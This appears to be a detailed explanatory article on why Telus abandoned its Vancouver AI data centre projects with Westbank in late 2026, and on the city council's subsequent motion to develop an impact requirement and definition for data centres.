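On Saturday 14 November, four weeks after the election, Daily Hive's *Telus no longer a partner* reported that Telus had dropped both Vancouver projects. A Telus spokesperson said the company had "decided not to proceed" with developing them alongside Westbank. Westbank confirmed the split and said it was "proceeding with a new partnership", but did not name the partner. On 18 November the new council told city staff to write rules for data centres.

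### What Telus still planned to build

Telus kept the Kamloops expansion, which it now expected to reach 20 MW by the end of 2028. In May it had promised 25 MW there, with an opening in late 2026. The two dates are hard to compare because a data centre can open long before it reaches full size. Telus had announced about 151 MW across three sites and was now committed only to the 20 MW at Kamloops. At its ratio of 2 kilowatts per GPU, that is enough for about 10,000 GPUs, down from 75,500.

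Telus was also looking for development partners and locations elsewhere in British Columbia, and promised more details in the coming months. Its spokesperson Richard Gilhooley told Galea and Castaldo that new sites would help it meet growing demand at its existing data centres. Telus was therefore staying in the business, and if its account of demand is right, it did not leave Vancouver for lack of customers.

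### Who gave which explanation

Neither company gave a public reason for the split. Press explanations came from an anonymous source and from context that reporters added.

| Who | What they offered as a reason |
| --- | --- |
| Telus | None |
| Westbank | None |
| Federal AI minister's office | None; it referred questions to Telus |
| Anonymous source in the Globe and Mail | Lack of local support |
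| Galea and Castaldo | Noted heavy local opposition and a recent shift in Telus's AI investment strategy |
| BetaKit | Repeated the Globe's source and noted Telus's debt and falling share price |
| Daily Hive | Noted that Telus had changed its chief executive |

BetaKit relied on the Globe's source for the point about local support, so only one person's account supports the claim that opposition caused Telus to leave.

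### Local opposition

The source, whom Galea and Castaldo describe as familiar with the matter, told them that Telus had reconsidered because of a lack of local support. The source said that opposition in Vancouver would have made it challenging to proceed, but that Telus remained open to opportunities at the same sites. The Globe withheld the source's name because the source was not authorized to speak publicly.

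This is useful evidence, and the timing fits, since Telus's withdrawal became public after an election that had removed nearly all of the projects' supporters from council. But the explanation also suits Telus, because investors would probably rather hear that the neighbours objected than that the company could not afford the project. Still, Telus could have given this explanation openly if it wanted people to believe it. It may have seen little benefit in blaming Vancouver households that buy its phone and internet service.

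Opposition explains the loss of M3, the Mount Pleasant building, better than the loss of the downtown site. M3 needed a rezoning from a council full of critics. The city already allowed data storage at the downtown site, so Telus could have given up M3 and kept the larger project. But Telus would still have needed approval for the new building downtown, and the protesters opposed both projects.

The same opposition did not drive out Westbank or deter the partners it says it has found. Those partners may have been more willing than Telus to take the risk, or may have had fewer customers in the city to offend. Westbank had also already invested in both properties, so Telus could leave more easily.

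Opponents welcomed the news. Ecosocialists Vancouver reposted Galea and Castaldo's article with the comment "protest can make a difference still!" BC Green leader Emily Lowan, who had just won a seat in the provincial legislature, also celebrated. She said the projects had been "pushed through with no public accountability" and pointed to the thousands of people who had protested, according to *Telus pulls out of AI data centre projects in Vancouver* (Jäger, 2026). The known crowd estimates for May and June total between 1,500 and 2,000, and many people probably went to both marches, so whether "thousands" is accurate depends on how many people joined later protests.

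Lowan still wanted a provincial moratorium, and was more specific than in May about what should end it. She called on the new provincial government to require public hearings before any major data centre is approved, set up independent oversight of AI in schools and workplaces, and protect the grid, water supplies and household bills.

### Telus's money and its new chief executive

Darren Entwistle retired as Telus's chief executive at the end of June, seven weeks after announcing the Vancouver projects. Victor Dodig, who had run the bank CIBC, took over. He inherited an expensive plan when Telus's debt was growing and its shares had lost nearly a quarter of their value since January. Telus had also cut its dividend, and Dodig was selling businesses it had bought in earlier years.

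Entwistle planned for Telus to buy the chips itself for some of the data centres. According to Galea and Castaldo, some analysts told investors this was costly and risky because the chips could become outdated and need replacing. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, and a chip earns money only while customers will pay to use it.

A rough calculation shows why this would worry a company with a lot of debt. If the 63,000 chips planned for Vancouver cost US$30,000 each, an illustrative figure, the total would be about US$1.9 billion. Replacing them every five years would cost nearly US$380 million a year, not including buildings, electricity or staff.

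Under Dodig, AI data centres became more central to Telus's plans, but the company wanted a different part of the business. It could use its large fibre network to connect data centres that other companies built. Dodig also told analysts that Telus was looking at data centre "shells", which are buildings with a secured power supply but no computers. The tenant brings the chips and takes the risk that they lose their value.

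This change of strategy is a good reason for Telus to abandon the deal it announced in May, but a weaker reason to leave the sites altogether. Westbank could have provided the buildings as shells, with Telus supplying the fibre or finding a tenant to buy the chips. Such an arrangement may be what the Globe's source meant by future "opportunities at these sites". If Telus considered a smaller role and rejected it, local opposition could have been the deciding reason.

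Dodig, the new chief executive, changed the strategy, and his arrival explains why the change came in the second half of the year. The reasons for it were mostly financial, though, so his arrival is hard to count as a separate cause.

### Westbank's finances

Westbank's own troubles may have made Telus more cautious. A court had appointed a receiver for another Westbank project site in downtown Vancouver, according to a Daily Hive headline. A receiver takes control of a property, usually at a lender's request, and can sell it to repay a debt. Developers often hold each project in a separate company, so a receiver at one site does not mean Westbank is about to lose the others, but it still gives reason for caution to anyone planning to spend years and a lot of money in a Westbank building.

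Allied Properties, the real estate trust that had lent Westbank money for 150 West Georgia, was also in financial difficulty. Daily Hive's *Allied REIT seeks leadership change amid $4-billion debt, Westbank loan uncertainty* reported on 12 November that Allied was looking for a new chief executive. Allied had lost about $870 million in the first nine months of 2026, mostly because it lowered the estimated value of its properties, and owed about $4.08 billion. It had set aside another $44 million for loans that borrowers might not repay.

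In late October, Allied disclosed another delay in recovering money tied to a project in downtown Vancouver, almost certainly 150 West Georgia. It had previously expected to recover about $125 million in December. Allied had also just cut its payments to investors by 90%, which it expected to free up about $126 million a year to pay down debt, roughly the same as the delayed amount.

The delay became public more than two weeks before Telus's departure did. Allied may have already known that Telus was leaving, or the sale it hoped for may have been going slowly. Nobody has publicly said that Westbank's finances drove Telus away, so this is the most speculative of the possible causes.

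Telus most likely left because it had a new chief executive, too much debt and an expensive plan, and because local opposition made the Vancouver part of that plan slower and less certain. Kamloops was cheaper to keep because Telus already had a data centre there, and keeping it did not require a vote from Vancouver's council. There is too little evidence to say whether Telus would have stayed if Vancouver had welcomed it.

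### Westbank's new partners

Westbank told BetaKit that it had already chosen its new partners and would announce them in the coming months. A spokesperson said the partners were Canadian and "will meet sovereignty requirements".

Westbank could truthfully call its partner Canadian even if a Canadian pension fund paid for the building and an American company rented the computers inside it. By early December, Westbank had not publicly answered the most important questions: who would own the chips, who would operate them and who the customers would be.

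Westbank also had a strong reason to sound confident. Westbank and Allied had hoped to sell a large part of the downtown site to a Canadian data centre operator, and Telus would have been an obvious buyer. A site with a named operator and a committed electricity supply is easier to sell or borrow against than one with an unfinished basement and no tenant. Westbank's statement is good evidence of what it wanted to do, but weaker evidence that it had the money.

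Federal policy made a new partnership more plausible. The latest budget set a target of 500 MW of new computing capacity in Canada, and the two Vancouver projects would provide about a quarter of that at full size. Ottawa could help by promising to buy some of the capacity or guaranteeing debt. But Telus had signed the memorandum with the federal government, so the new partners would probably need their own agreement. The minister's office would say only that it remained committed to secure computing capacity in Canada.

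### The vote of 18 November

Lucy Maloney's motion came back to a much friendlier council. Daily Hive's *Vancouver City Council's first 11 motions signal a strong change in direction* (2026) lists it among the first proposals from members of the new council, alongside stronger rights for tenants. Another motion, on the city government's own use of AI, had dropped off the agenda by 13 November, and it was unclear whether it would return. Sean Orr had proposed rules on that subject in July.

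According to Jäger, Maloney told council that data centres can use vast quantities of water and energy, create noise and pollution, and employ fewer people than other industrial uses. She described their growth in the United States and elsewhere as a cautionary tale. Her point about jobs fits the evidence from Virginia. Her point about water is much less certain for Vancouver, where water use depends more on the cooling design than on the size of the building. However, Telus's promise of low water use no longer applied after the company left.

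Kris Krüg, who heads a local AI industry association, also spoke. He asked council to apply two tests to new AI infrastructure: "is the harm acceptable and does the public share in the returns". He thought Vancouver should invest in its own AI computing so that residents would not have to buy it from Silicon Valley on someone else's terms.

The motion passed unanimously. Mike Klassen, the only ABC councillor to keep his seat, had voted against the July version but did not oppose this one. Telus's exit four days earlier may have made the vote easier, because nobody could now accuse council of driving the company away.

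### What changed since July

The main clause is nearly the same as in Maloney's July motion, but staff now have a firmer instruction.

| Subject | July 2026, defeated | November 2026, passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task for staff | "urgently report back on how to develop" an impact requirement | "urgently develop" one |
| Name | Data Centre Public Impact Requirement | Bulk Data Storage Public Impact Requirement |
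| What applicants must do | Pay for an outside assessment before rezoning or permitting | The same |
| What it must cover | Water, emissions, air pollution, noise, heat and jobs | The same |
| Definition of an AI data centre | None requested | Staff to write one, under Solomon Yi-Kieran's amendment |
| Payments from developers | Staff to look at options such as a larger amenity contribution | "Possible fees", in the Globe's description before the vote |

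The change in the first row removes a step. Under the July version, staff would have come back with advice on how to create a requirement, and council would then have had to tell them to write it. Now staff can start writing it, but they have no known deadline, and "urgently" could mean January or next summer.

It is less clear what happened to the other July clauses, and some of them matter a great deal:

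- Clause B would have had staff check projects against the city's climate targets. The impact assessment covers emissions anyway, so losing this clause would do the least damage.
- Clause C would have produced local evidence on noise from the converted data centre at 175 West Cordova. Without it, staff might have to set limits using studies from other cities.
- Clause D concerned low-frequency noise, which the noise by-law handles badly. An assessor could find that M3 would hum all night and still conclude that it complied with the by-law.
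- Clause E would have explored a special licence and yearly public figures on water, power and noise. Without something like this, nobody would routinely check whether the assessment had been right.
- Clause G would have made M3 wait for the new rules.

The known text of the requirement also leaves out household electricity bills. Yi-Kieran had told The Martlet in the summer that a moratorium was necessary until there was a reliable way to ensure that AI data centres were not pushing bills up. An assessment of water, noise and jobs cannot do that, and the city does not set electricity rates. By Yi-Kieran's standard, then, the vote did not weaken the case for a moratorium. Orr's biggest concern, by contrast, was the lack of a framework for assessing the impacts, and Maloney's motion was meant to create something close to that.

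### Why the definition matters

The city can allow, forbid or set conditions on a use only if its by-laws describe that use clearly enough for officials to recognise it. Vancouver's by-laws currently put a small building full of hospital records and a 100 MW AI data centre in the same category, "bulk data storage".

That category probably explains the requirement's new name, because staff can attach a rule to it without creating a new category. But the rule would also apply to ordinary storage unless staff separate the two, as Yi-Kieran's amendment asks them to do.

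A separate definition could let staff require a full impact assessment for AI data centres and a simpler one for storage. Council could also ban AI data centres in some areas while still allowing other servers there. Sites where zoning already permits bulk data storage might no longer qualify automatically for AI, in which case council would have to decide on some projects that officials can now approve by themselves.

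Writing the definition will be difficult. Staff could base it on the building's purpose, but an operator can switch the same GPUs from AI to scientific simulations or video, and neighbours would still hear the fans. Staff could instead base it on the type of chip, but operators replace chips every few years, so inspectors would have to keep checking which ones each building used.

Electricity is easier to measure, and it is closely related to heat and cooling noise. The choice of threshold would then decide which projects count. A threshold of 50 MW, the figure that the Council of Canadians uses for "hyperscale", would cover the downtown project at full size and miss M3. BC Hydro's threshold of 10 MW would cover both. (The Chicago data centre whose fans kept its neighbours awake could draw up to 10 MW, so even that limit might miss some noisy buildings.)

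Staff could also use power per square metre. M3 would draw about 3.1 kilowatts for each square metre that Westbank requested, and the downtown building about 2.7. A limit based on power density would treat the two projects alike even though one is four times larger. It would also cover small buildings packed with GPUs, but a developer might avoid it by adding empty floor space. A limit that combined total power and density would be harder to avoid.

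### Whether the rule would cover the two projects

Council directed its staff to develop a requirement, so the vote itself imposed nothing on Westbank or other applicants. In late November, MobileSyrup's *Vancouver considering stricter rules, oversight for AI data centres* accurately described the city as still "considering" stricter rules.

Council can refuse or delay M3 with or without the new rule, because nobody has a right to a rezoning. It could reject the application, or postpone the hearing until Westbank supplies an independent assessment. Westbank could complain that the city was changing the requirements more than a year after the company applied, but it would still need council to pass the by-law.

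The wording could still cause a dispute over whether the rule covers M3. The July motion required an assessment "prior to rezoning or permitting", which would naturally include M3, because council has not yet rezoned the site. Jäger describes the November version as applying before a rezoning or permit "can commence". If the final rule uses similar wording, Westbank could argue that its rezoning commenced in September 2025 and that the rule came too late to apply. Staff can avoid this by naming M3 or stating that the rule covers applications already under review.

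The requirement would be harder to apply to the downtown site, because council allowed bulk data storage there in 2023 and Westbank does not need a new decision on the use of the land. The requirement could still apply before the city issues a permit for the ten-storey building, if staff finish it in time and give it a firm legal basis. But council can refuse a rezoning more freely than city officials can refuse a permit for a use the zoning allows.

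The new definition could matter more at that site than the assessment. If Vancouver makes AI data centres a separate use, someone will have to decide whether the 2023 permission for "bulk data storage" still includes them. Westbank would say it does, because the old definition made no distinction. The city could settle the question by amending the by-law for the site, but Westbank and Allied would have good reason to fight an amendment that lowered the property's value.

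The requirement might most clearly affect projects that have attracted little attention. The proposal to convert bakery space at 3438 Lougheed Highway needs only a permit, so under the current rules it could go ahead without a council vote. A requirement that applies "prior to permitting" would give the site's neighbours an independent assessment too, if the city adopts it before deciding on the permit. It probably wouldn't apply to the data centre at 3448 Cornett Road, which already has its development permit.

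### Where the two applications stood in early December

M3's rezoning application remained open after Telus left because Westbank had filed it. On 27 November, *Council attempts to tackle the many unknowns* (Dellplain, 2026) reported that the next round of public consultation was "on the horizon". The city does not appear to have announced dates for the consultation or a new public hearing by early December.

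If the city consults residents before an independent assessment is ready, they will again have to comment without knowing how loud the building would be or how it would be cooled. They will also not know who would run it unless Westbank has named its partners by then.

Westbank told BetaKit that it was proceeding with the projects "as planned", but it cannot open M3 by the end of 2026, the date Telus had promised. After the consultation, Westbank would still need a council vote, a workable plan for the waste heat, a by-law, a development permit and a building permit, and would then have to convert the building. It had not published a new opening date for either site.

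There was no public sign that the city had issued a permit for the ten-storey downtown data centre, or that Westbank had applied for one since July. Telus's 2029 target might still be possible there, but the new partners would first have to settle the design, find the money and secure much more electricity than the 39 MW BC Hydro had committed.
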